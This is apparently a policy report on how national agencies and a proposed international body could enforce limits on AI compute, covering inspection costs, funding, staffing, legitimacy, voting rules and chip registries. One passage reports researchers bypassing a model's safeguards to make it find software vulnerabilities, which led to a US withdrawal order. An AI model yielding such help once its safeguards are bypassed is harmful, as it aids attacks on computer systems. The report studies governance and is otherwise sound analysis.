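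A budget of $10 million for 18 inspectors is about $560,000 each, and the IAEA's whole 2015 safeguards budget works out to roughly $500,000 per inspector. Both figures are in 2015 prices and would be about $700,000 to $770,000 in 2026. They cover laboratories, equipment, travel and analysts as well as inspectors' salaries. BIS's 2027 request for its enforcement unit comes to about $480,000 per new position, counting both agents and support staff. At $500,000 to $750,000 each, 500 inspectors would cost $250 million to $375 million a year.

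Counting by site gives a similar result. Iran had declared 27 nuclear facilities and other locations at the time, so the extra $10 million came to about $370,000 per site. At that rate, inspecting 500 data centres would cost $185 million in 2015 prices, or about $255 million in 2026 prices. This estimate is probably low, because the IAEA was already inspecting Iran and the $10 million covered only the additional work.

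The agreement between these figures is not a strong reason to trust them. Iran's sites ranged from a large enrichment plant to small laboratories, whereas data centres look much alike, which should make them cheaper to inspect. But the IAEA already had laboratories and methods developed over decades, which a new agency would lack. Findlay (2025), in *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy "Boom"*, notes that even the IAEA's secretariat cannot estimate what its safeguards will cost over the coming decades. Estimates for a new agency in a faster-moving field could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

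Even at twice the price, the agency would cost about as much each year as one 14,000-chip cluster. A government that cites cost as its reason for rejecting the agency probably has other reasons.

### Who should pay?

A national agency relies on its own government for funding, and that government may withhold money the legislature has approved. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million in emergency funding that Congress had approved for BIS. This was 10.5% of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The senior Republican and senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee challenged the decision. A few months later, the same administration asked Congress for the largest budget increase in the agency's history.

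Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that BIS can pay for itself. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that the department wanted 290 more agents and 23 support specialists for nearly $152 million, and that he told Congress fines would bring in far more. Penalties did rise from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, the basis for the administration's claim of an eighteen-fold increase. But $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties came from one company, Cadence, and 2024 was a very low year after the $300 million fine on Seagate in 2023. BIS could not plan a payroll around income that varies so much. An agency funded by fines would also have a reason to pursue rich companies and neglect the middlemen who do much of the smuggling.

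International agencies get most of their money from members' dues. Each IAEA member pays between 0.001% and 25% of the agency's regular budget. On the same scale, the largest contributor to a $375 million compute agency would pay about $94 million and the smallest $3,750. Every member would then have a stake in the agency, but one or two large members could leave it short of money by withholding their dues.

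Defense One reports that in June 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency could not meet its payroll unless members paid their overdue dues by mid-August. They owed €250 million, more than half of the agency's annual regular budget. Matthew Sharp, a nuclear policy researcher at MIT, thought the United States was very likely a main cause of the shortfall. The agency was still reporting on Iran in November, but its inspectors had spent part of the year unsure whether they would be paid, while the United States was demanding that Iran readmit them.

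A compute agency could protect itself by collecting dues a year or two ahead and holding them in reserve. It could also adopt the IAEA's rule that a member more than two years behind on dues loses its vote unless the other members excuse it. Neither measure would help for long if the United States or China decided the agency was finding too much.

Members can also make voluntary contributions, which paid for all the IAEA's work on the Iran deal through 2016. Findlay suggests that countries planning their first reactors pay in advance into a fund for the inspections they will later need. Countries planning large data centres could pay into a similar fund. But donors tend to fund work that serves their own interests, and an agency that relied on American donations to inspect Chinese data centres would have trouble looking neutral.

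If the agency collected a levy on chips directly from manufacturers, it would be harder for any one government to threaten its funding. The world probably spent well over $200 billion on AI chips in 2026. A 0.2% levy on $200 billion would raise $400 million and add about $100 to the price of a $50,000 chip. The agency's income would grow with the number of chips it had to track, and few factories would have to pay. However, the agency would benefit financially from chip sales that it might have to restrict. Governments would also have to pass laws to impose the levy, and those that host the factories, above all Taiwan and the United States, could later repeal them.

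Companies could pay sooner than governments. In a June 2026 open letter to two Anthropic authors, *An IAEA for AI*, cknoll (2026) proposed that Anthropic put up about $1 billion to found an international verification agency. At $375 million a year, the agency would spend that in less than three years. If it invested the money and spent 4% a year, it would have $40 million annually, enough for 50 to 80 inspectors.

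The obvious objection is that a regulated company would be funding its regulator. The letter acknowledges this and compares it to the long-standing concern about the Gates Foundation's influence on the World Health Organization, but notes that Anthropic's case would be worse because the foundation is not regulated. To address this, the letter proposes holding Anthropic's money in escrow until a set number of other contributors have joined, and requiring contributions from every developer that wants to be recognized as a legitimate member of the frontier.

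The escrow would keep Anthropic from becoming the sole funder while its competitors waited. But the companies sharing the cost would still share an interest in lenient inspections. Making recognition depend on payment could also shut out small developers, or those that publish their models for free, for reasons unrelated to safety.

Compulsory fees would be better than donations because companies can't withhold them after an unwelcome decision. Nuclear reactor operators pay most of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget through fees, and drug companies pay a large share of the cost of reviewing new medicines. Critics still worry that regulators come to see these companies as customers. Donations would be most useful before an agency exists, to pay for research on verification that any later agency could use.

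### Can an agency hire people who understand AI?

Most US civil servants can't earn much more than $195,000 a year, while senior researchers at the leading AI companies often earn over $1 million, including shares. International agencies pay salaries closer to those of the civil service. In March 2026 the State Department was pressing the IAEA to cut costs and reconsider what it paid inspectors and other staff.

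Electrical engineers, network technicians and accountants could do much of the work, so most inspectors would not have to be AI researchers. If 50 of the 500 inspectors had to be able to read training code and recognise a disguised run, paying each of them $1 million would cost $50 million a year, which would fit within a budget of $375 million. The difficulty would be political, because member governments would have to agree to pay a specialist several times as much as the director-general.

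BIS is less able to do this. Its 2027 budget request includes $11.7 million for 38 specialised engineers and technical experts, or about $308,000 each including overheads. It has also had trouble keeping staff. About 9% of its positions were vacant at the end of the 2024 financial year, and Reuters reported that posts for export control officers in China went unfilled and that senior career officials resigned.

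Governments and companies could lend experts instead. The IAEA already uses specialists whose governments pay their salaries, and Findlay expects it to need more of them if nuclear power expands. Borrowing experts would be the quickest way to staff a compute agency, but China would not readily admit an American expert who expected to return to a US national laboratory, let alone to OpenAI. The agency would at least have to make inspectors sell their shares in AI companies and temporarily bar them from working for companies they had inspected. These rules would make recruitment harder, because the best-qualified candidates own the most shares.

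The IAEA and the OPCW normally limit professional staff to about seven years' service. The limit keeps jobs open to many nationalities, but it also means the agencies lose experienced people. It would do less harm in a compute agency, where technical knowledge goes out of date in much less than seven years.

### How long does it take to start inspections?

| Inspection system | Start of talks or first proposal | Agreement on the text | First inspections | Total time |
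|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1953 | 1956 | Early 1960s | About 8 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1992 | June 1997 | About 17 years |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | 1981 | 1987 | July 1988 | About 7 years |
| New START | 2009 | April 2010 | April 2011 | About 2 years |
| Iran deal | 2013 | July 2015 | January 2016 | Under 3 years |

Negotiation and ratification took most of this time. The OPCW's inspectors started work within about five weeks of the Chemical Weapons Convention taking effect, because a preparatory commission had spent four years recruiting and training them. The United States and the Soviet Union, which did not have to set up a new international body, began inspecting each other's missile bases seven months after signing their 1987 treaty.

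The quickest cases relied on experienced inspectors. New START copied much of an earlier treaty, under which the United States and Russia had inspected each other for 15 years. In Iran, the IAEA already had inspectors at the main sites and confirmed within six months of the deal that Iran had carried out its first commitments. UN inspectors entered Iraq even faster in 1991, within six weeks of the Security Council's order, but Iraq had just lost a war.

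Delay would harm a compute agency more than it harmed the nuclear and chemical inspectorates. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model that takes three months to train on 14,000 B200s today would, two years from now, need only about 1,600 for the same three months. After the eight years that the IAEA took, it would need two or three, and inspectors could not find them by visiting large data centres. The trend may well slow before then, but an agency that took even five years to start would have to monitor far smaller sites than its founders planned for.

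Enlarging an existing agency takes time too. The House bill for 2027 would give BIS the full $450 million, $215 million more than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate bill would give it $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither bill had become law by early December, two months into the financial year. BIS is running on temporary funding until 11 December, and a Republican senator quoted in Trapnell (2026), *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, expects another stopgap until February or March.

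If the increase arrives in March 2027, BIS will have to recruit 370 enforcement staff, get them security clearances and train them. Its enforcement unit added only 76 positions between 2013 and 2024. Most of its field offices have 10 to 12 agents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS budget would mean more outreach, enforcement* (2025), so experienced staff would spend much of their time training recruits. BIS is very unlikely to reach full strength before 2028. Its agents can investigate smugglers in the meantime, whereas a new international agency could not inspect anything until governments agreed to let it in.

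To save time, the letter to Anthropic proposes founding the agency early and making the development of verification methods its first task. It estimates that the institution will take about a decade to build and the methods much less. A preparatory commission like the OPCW's could develop the methods before ratification, but it could also be left waiting indefinitely for the treaty to take effect. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions opened for signature in 1996, and its preparatory commission has since built a worldwide network of sensors that detects underground tests. But the treaty still has not taken effect because countries including the United States and China have not ratified it, so the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site.

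## Which option would be more legitimate?

An enforcer is legitimate if it has the right to make rules and expect people to obey them. BIS has a fairly good claim to that right over Americans and a weak one over everyone else. MOFCOM's claim is weaker still, because Chinese voters cannot remove the people who run it. An international compute agency could have the best claim to enforce a worldwide cap, because governments would have agreed to it, but much would depend on how its members voted.

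### Five tests

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes the right to penalize non-compliance. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. People can be wrong about this, so their belief doesn't prove that an institution is legitimate in the normative sense.

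Buchanan and Keohane judge a global institution's legitimacy by whether it has the continuing consent of democratic states, respects basic human rights, provides benefits that people could not get otherwise, and is open enough for outsiders to check whether it does what it promises. They think the consent of states is not enough, because many governments do not speak for their people, but that it would be unrealistic to hold a global institution to the same democratic standards as a state.

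Five tests for an enforcer of compute controls follow from this:

- **Consent:** whether the people it binds, or governments that speak for them, have agreed to its authority.
- **Representation:** whether those people have a say in its rules.
- **Accountability:** whether it must give reasons, and whether anyone can overturn its decisions or dismiss its leaders.
- **Fairness:** whether it treats similar cases alike and spares the weak from carrying most of the burden.
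- **Performance:** whether it actually prevents the harm that justifies its power.

An enforcer can do well on one test because it does badly on another. For example, a single official can act within hours partly because nobody else has to agree.

### Dahl's argument against international democracy

The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1999 that international organisations cannot be democratic. He defined democracy as popular control over a government's decisions. Even in old democracies, he observed, citizens have little control over foreign policy, because the issues are remote and leaders usually decide before the public has formed a view. In an international organisation, citizens have to work through their own government, which is only one of many members. They also lack the shared parties, newspapers and sense of identity that make a national debate possible. Officials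 and experts therefore bargain with each other under little public control.

The underlying dilemma is about size. In a small country, each citizen has more influence over the government, but the government has less influence over important problems. Malaysian voters can replace their government, but no Malaysian government can stop a dangerous training run in Texas. A world body might be able to stop it, but a Malaysian voter would have almost no influence over that body. Dahl wanted countries to count the loss of democracy as a disadvantage of international organisations and to stop calling those organisations democratic, but he did not conclude that countries should reject them.

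The main reply came from another political scientist, Andrew Moravcsik, who thought Dahl was comparing international organisations with an ideal that no country meets. Democracies routinely give power to unelected central bankers, judges and regulators, and voters accept this because the tasks are narrow and elected politicians set the limits. By this reasoning, an international body with a narrow task, supervised by elected governments, would be no less legitimate. In later work with Robert Keohane and Stephen Macedo, Moravcsik added that such bodies can even strengthen democracy at home, for example by helping governments resist powerful industries.

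The reply to Dahl's objection is convincing for inspectors who count chips and publish what they find, but less so for a council that decides how large a training run may be, since those limits affect jobs, medicine and military power. A parliament can also rewrite the law governing its central bank, but it can't rewrite a treaty without the other members' agreement.

### How accountable is BIS?

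BIS answers to Americans mainly through elected politicians. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* describes how Congress has delegated export control to the executive. Congress can take that power back, cut the agency's budget or question its leaders. Under *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the 2018 Act in the U.S. Code, the President must also notify one committee in each chamber before changing the export regulations and explain the reasons. The committees can object, but this section gives them no power to stop the change.

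The same section exempts BIS's export rules, including November's rule on remote access, from requirements that most American agencies face. BIS doesn't have to publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments or defend the result in court. A company has a right to a hearing before BIS fines it, but not before BIS adds it to the Entity List, even though being cut off from American technology may hurt it far more than a fine.

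In July 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji Esquel Textile, a Chinese spinning mill, on the Entity List for using forced labour in Xinjiang, which the company denies. The company challenged the listing in court. According to *Contrary to National Security*, a law review article on the list, it complained that it had received no notice. It also argued that the 2018 Act allowed listings for reasons such as terrorism and weapons, but not for human rights abuses.

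The appeal court in Washington rejected the company's argument about the Act. Katsas (2022) explained for the court in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* that judges can step in only if an agency has plainly broken a clear and specific command in the statute. An ordinary mistake in reading the law is not enough. Katsas quoted an earlier judgment that called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Even a company that gets into court may not see all the evidence, because the Commerce Department's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) bars anyone without clearance from seeing classified material given to the judge.

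In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, thinks the ruling could help listed companies but expects courts to keep upholding most of BIS's decisions. Companies may gain even less, because the Court based its ruling largely on a statute that Congress has exempted BIS from. Moloney recommends that officials give listed companies factual reasons, cite the part of the 2018 Act they rely on and set realistic deadlines for removals. BIS could do all this without a new law or much loss of secrecy.

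Foreigners are in a worse position. About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and, apart from American citizens abroad, cannot vote for the government that writes BIS's rules. One defence is that being affected by a decision doesn't by itself give anyone a right to vote on it, or every country would vote on every other country's interest rates. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, an essay on the philosopher Tom Christiano's work, argues that affected interests do not in general justify global democracy, partly because countries do not yet depend on each other enough. But a data-centre operator in Johor is more than affected, because BIS gives it orders and can punish it for disobeying.

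The operator accepted conditions when it bought American chips, which is a kind of consent, but that consent would count for more if the operator could buy equally good chips elsewhere. On fairness, BIS has trouble explaining why American firms in Johor need no licence when Malaysian firms do. The US government's 25% charge on H200 sales to China also gives it a financial interest in its own licensing decisions.

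### How accountable is MOFCOM?

China's legislature formally approves the minister of commerce, but the Communist Party controls who sits in the legislature and whom it appoints. No opposition party can campaign against an export rule, and Chinese newspapers can't freely investigate how the ministry applies one. If the ministry refuses a company a licence, the company can ask for an administrative review, which the ministry itself conducts. The 2020 Export Control Law makes the result final, so the company can't go to court.

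MOFCOM nevertheless did better than BIS on one formal point in the autumn of 2026 by taking comments on its draft technology catalogue before deciding, although exporters had to register in the meantime. Chinese companies can also lobby officials, who have reason to listen because they want the industry to grow. This may improve the rules, but it gives ordinary citizens no way to remove the people who made them.

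Foreign buyers are in much the same position under the Chinese and American agencies. A German motor maker that needs Chinese magnets has no more say in Beijing than a Malaysian data centre has in Washington. American elections make BIS more legitimate for Americans, but not much more legitimate for Malaysians. A foreign government that resents both agencies might see little difference between them, even though one belongs to a democracy.

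### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how far one country's export law can reach. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding access to both models by any foreign national without a licence, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that day that it was switching both models off for everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026), because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

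The letter followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its later post that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

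The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS tell a single company it needs a licence, if its goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. BIS does this through "is informed" letters, which it had often sent to chip companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government does not publish such letters, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

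The first legal difficulty was that the letter covered every foreigner, although the regulation concerns particular countries. For example, a Canadian nurse using Fable to summarise articles needed a licence under a rule about Chinese and Russian spies.

The other difficulty was whether using a model is an export at all. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. The letter went against BIS's long-standing advice on remote use, and Congress would hardly have needed to consider the Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software to recover its source code, and BIS's rules do not treat giving that software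 to a foreigner in the United States as an export of the code.

Rozenshtein called the legal basis "plausible" three days after the order, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. One argument for it is that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. The letter weakened this argument because it named the models, not particular answers. Harvard Law Review concluded that the authority was new and uncertain, which is the better judgement because it rests on the letter's text. The government relied on a real statute but used it in a way that no court had approved.

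The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. Three days later the government let some American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the following day.

In return, Anthropic made promises that included early government access to its most capable new models and computing power for government research. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That may be a reasonable aim for an American official, but it gives users in other countries little reason to think anyone was protecting their interests. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, yet British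 users lost access along with everyone else.

The order worked very quickly. One cabinet secretary signed a letter, and within hours a company had withdrawn its most powerful models worldwide. No international body could have done this in 2026, and if the danger had been real, waiting for a council vote might have caused serious harm. But because the order moved so fast, nobody outside the government checked the evidence first.

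An emergency power needs a prompt review afterwards to be accountable. The ISIA's director-general could also act alone, but only for 30 days unless the council agreed. The US government could adopt a similar rule for "is informed" letters, with review by a judge or a congressional committee. But it seems to have moved away from this kind of accountability. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a new American framework for approving AI models. The government had not made the framework public, so it was unclear which models it covered.

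### Would an international agency be any better?

BIS has almost as many steps between voters and decisions as the ISIA would, although having too many steps is the usual complaint about international agencies. American voters choose a president, who appoints a commerce secretary and an under secretary, who directs BIS's officers. Under the ISIA, the president's appointee would sit on a council, which would appoint a director-general to direct the inspectors. The main difference is that all the officials in the BIS chain answer to one electorate. On an ISIA council of 15 members, American voters could replace their own representative and still be outvoted on every decision.

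The other complaint about a new international body is that many of its members would be dictatorships. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, with 72% of the world's people living in the autocracies. When such a government signs a treaty, its citizens have had little say in it. This is why Buchanan and Keohane give special weight to the consent of democratic states.

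A compute agency can't leave the autocracies out, however, because a cap without China would fail the test of performance. The fairest compromise would be to admit China but make the agency more open than some of its members. It could publish how each government voted and why, let developers and governments appeal to independent judges, and give national parliaments the right to question their delegates. Chinese citizens would still have no vote, but they and everyone else could see more of the agency's reasoning than of MOFCOM's. Donations from AI companies would weaken the agency's legitimacy, because people would wonder whom it served.

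An international agency's clearest advantage would be consent. If Malaysia joined, its government would have accepted the rules, would vote on changes and could leave. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offers Malaysia none of these things. BIS has the better claim to enforce a rule that covers only American companies, because American voters can change the rule and foreigners have less at stake. But no national agency can claim the right to impose a cap on every country. The case for an international agency still depends on why states join, since weaker states that signed only to get chips would have consented only in a weak sense.

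### Three ways to count votes

Suppose the agency's members are the 193 states of the United Nations, and they vote on lowering the limit for a training run from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. If the change needs two thirds of the votes, a group of countries with more than one third can block it. In general, if a decision needs a share *q* of the votes, a group with a share greater than 1 − *q* can block it.

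| Basis for votes | United States | China | India | Who could block the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Any 65 states |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 18% | China and India together |
| AI compute | 75% | 15% | Part of the other 10% | The United States alone |

If each of the 193 member states has one vote, a change that requires a two-thirds majority needs 129 votes, so 65 states can block it. The 65 smallest members have only about 1% of the world's people. A simple majority takes 97 votes, and the 97 smallest members, which together have fewer people than the United States, could outvote the United States, China and India combined. Small states would value this protection, but large ones would be unlikely to put their AI industries under such a council.

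Voting by population would treat people more equally. China and India, with about 35% of the world's population, could block the change together, but neither could block it alone. The United States would need partners with another 29% of the world's people to block it, and India and the European Union combined have only 23%.

The weakness of this rule is that governments would cast the votes, and most of the votes would belong to governments that nobody freely elected and that don't have to listen to their people. V-Dem's figure of 72% includes India, which V-Dem has classed as an autocracy since 2017. Many people dispute that classification, but even if India is counted as a democracy, autocracies would hold about 54% of the votes.

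Voting by compute would give the most say to the countries that have to change their behaviour. With 75% of the votes, the United States could lower the limit, raise it again or block any change on its own. China and all the others would have 25% between them, too little to block even a decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. They would be paying for an agency that the United States controlled. The required share would have to be above 75% to give them a joint veto, and above 85% to give China a veto of its own.

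These shares are also uncertain. They come from a sample that covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in early 2025, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide what they have. If the American share were 60%, the United States could still win any simple-majority vote alone but would need allies to reach two thirds. The agency would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as American or Malaysian, which could shift many votes from one country to the other.

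If an international agency based countries' votes on their compute, it would help inspectors by giving countries a reason to declare their chips, since hiding them would mean fewer votes. But countries could also gain influence by building more data centres, so the voting rule would encourage the race the agency was meant to slow.

A combined voting rule can avoid the worst result of each method. If a change needed support from two thirds of the states, and those states had to hold two thirds of the compute, the United States could block it but not impose it. Any 65 states could also block it. China would still have no veto, so it would probably insist on one, like the one it would have under the MIRI agreement. Each added veto makes states more willing to join the agency but makes it harder for the agency to make decisions. If the agency deadlocked over lowering a compute cap, the cap would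 become weaker each year as training became more efficient.

### The Intelsat model

The best-known precedent for weighted votes is Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a shared system of communications satellites. Members voted according to how much they had invested. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with 61% of the vote, Western European members with 30.5%, and Australia, Canada and Japan with the remaining 8.5%.

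Comsat could have won every simple-majority vote, so the founders required important decisions to have Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5% in all. If the Europeans voted together against a decision, the other members had only 69.5%, so Europe could block it with half as many votes as Comsat.

A permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and tied each member's share to its use of the satellites. No member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. A major decision needed the support of either at least four members with two thirds of the votes or all but three members, whatever their shares. The largest user could therefore delay a decision but could not block it if nearly everyone else agreed. The American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s as other countries used the system more. A 40% ceiling in a body governing compute would end the United States'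 power to decide alone.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an AI project modeled on Intelsat. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would build AI, which goes well beyond enforcement, but its members would also ban frontier training outside it. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

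The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would split 15%. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. New members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get about 1% unless it bought more.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Decisions on releasing a model's weights, or on the goals and values it should have, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block these decisions, and so could any four other founders. Only countries would vote, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, but would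 still need the agreement of six founders.

Forethought also proposes a way to enforce the voting rule against the strongest member. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and each founder could shut down all of them and would hold part of the key to the models. Without such measures, a government with most of the compute could ignore a vote it had lost.

The plan's defenders can argue that the United States would not join on worse terms, and that some outside influence over AI is better than none. But Forethought itself admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". Intelsat's members were also buying a service, and could use fewer satellites if they disliked the terms. Countries would have to obey a compute cap even if they disliked it, so they have a stronger claim to an effective vote than Intelsat's members did.

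### A citizens' assembly

Under all these voting rules, governments cast the votes. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would also ask people directly. She called for a more global and democratic approach to AI in a Fortune essay (Landemore, 2023). *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, her August 2026 article in the magazine Noema, proposes three stages, with the fastest first in case there is little time.

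AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI that shows where regions disagree. People from many countries would debate and revise the draft online, in discussions run by AI systems. Countries would then hold citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lottery hear evidence and argue before making recommendations, and some would hold referendums. A global assembly, probably convened by the United Nations, would approve or replace the draft.

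Smaller trials suggest that the early stages are technically possible. Landemore cites an Anthropic survey in which an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 of the company's users across 159 countries in a week. In 2022, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. But a survey of a company's own users misses everyone who can't or won't use its products, and those people's views may differ the most from the users' views.

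The constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which gives critics a standard to cite. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips. BIS would most likely have to withhold those chips, so even this plan would depend on national export controls for its strongest penalty.

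Landemore accepts several objections to using AI to gather opinions: the first draft would have limited legitimacy, models have their own values, and nobody can fully see how they turn millions of answers into a text. She would compare several models and let people correct the result in later stages. She adds that many constitutions we now respect began by excluding women and were improved by later generations. This is true, and it supports correcting a process that began unfairly, but it does little to justify choosing an unfair one. The companies would also have a conflict of interest, because they would run the first consultation on how to govern themselves. Landemore relies on the United Nations to take over the process from them.

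The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2026 that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation. This matters most in the first stage, where an error in summarising opinions could affect everything that follows. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that assemblies meet briefly and then disband, whereas democracy depends on lasting groups of citizens who can keep pressing a government. An assembly that recommended a strict cap could not stop governments from loosening it two years later.

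Much would therefore depend on what governments did with an assembly's recommendations. Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, and the government held a referendum in 2018, in which 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter", but rejected some and weakened others. The Irish assembly had more effect because politicians gave the whole country a binding vote.

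A citizens' assembly should have a limited role in compute controls. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are good at setting values in advance and reviewing whether institutions followed them, but badly suited to emergencies, secret evidence and technical decisions. Ordinary people could sensibly debate how much risk they would accept for faster medical progress, or whether poor countries should get a guaranteed share of compute, but they should not have to choose between a limit of 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. An assembly could not have acted on the Amazon report in an afternoon, but it could have reviewed the government's reasons a few months later.

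If organisers chose a global assembly of 1,000 people by lottery in proportion to population, about 178 would come from India, 172 from China and 42 from the United States. Unlike delegates to an international council, members would not, in principle, follow their governments' instructions, but Chinese members might be afraid to contradict Beijing. The assembly could reduce this pressure by voting in secret and keeping members' names private, though secrecy would be hard to guarantee if members met online under state monitoring.

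### What people say in surveys

Surveys measure legitimacy in the sociological sense. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Only 44% of Americans trusted their own government. Most people outside the United States and China thus doubt the two governments whose agencies do most to control AI chips and materials today.

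A larger survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published the same year, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 76% wanted international laws on AI and 69% wanted regulation by their national government. Many people supported both, so the survey does not show that they would prefer an international agency to a national one. Neither survey asked about limits on compute or foreign inspectors, and support could fall once people learned that an agency might close a data centre in their own country. The European Union's high score suggests that people can trust a regulator above their national government, though several of the countries in Pew's survey belong to the EU and elect its parliament.

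## Can national agencies and an international body divide the work?

National agencies and an international body can divide the work, as they already do in aviation, banking and nuclear trade. The international body sets a standard and checks who meets it, while national agencies license companies, prosecute offenders and decide which countries to trade with. An international compute agency could check a country's laws and regulators, or it could send inspectors to count the chips. Either way, the main threat to a country that failed the check would be the loss of chip imports.

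### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, not companies. To get a certificate, Malaysia, for example, would pass a law requiring developers to get a licence before training or releasing a model above a compute threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP. Malaysia's own regulator would review the developers' plans and check that they used the hardware they had declared. The IAIO would then examine both the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it. If Malaysia were certified, it could buy advanced chips from the other members and sell them AI products. If not, the members would ban products that depend on Malaysian AI and refuse to supply Malaysia with the chips.

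Members might also have to write these trade bans into their own laws to keep their certificates. Governments are often reluctant to punish a violator because punishment is costly and each would rather leave it to the others. This requirement would make punishment the default, so a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

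The plan suits governments with secrets to protect. An American regulator would deal with American developers, so foreign inspectors would not need to see a model's code. A small country without specialists could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf. But the plan covers only civilian AI, so a government could escape it by moving a forbidden training run to a military data centre. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because customs officers can't tell from a product which AI system helped to design it.

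Chips are easier to withhold than AI products are to recognise, and Belfield builds a Secure Chips Agreement on them in four phases:

1. Manufacturers give every top-end chip a unique identifier, and a registry records who owns it. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Sellers record each handover. If chips disappear, the last recorded holder is responsible, which gives every company in the chain a reason to check its customers. Auditors visit at random.
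3. Manufacturers build in security features, such as location checks or limits on how many chips can work together.
4. Members stop supplying large quantities of chips to countries whose AI regulation an international agency has not certified.

The agreement could start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the essential steps in making top-end AI chips. Belfield thinks the threat of being cut off would last because the chips go out of date too quickly for a country to stockpile them. The agreement would hardly affect ordinary electronics, since fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips is of this kind.

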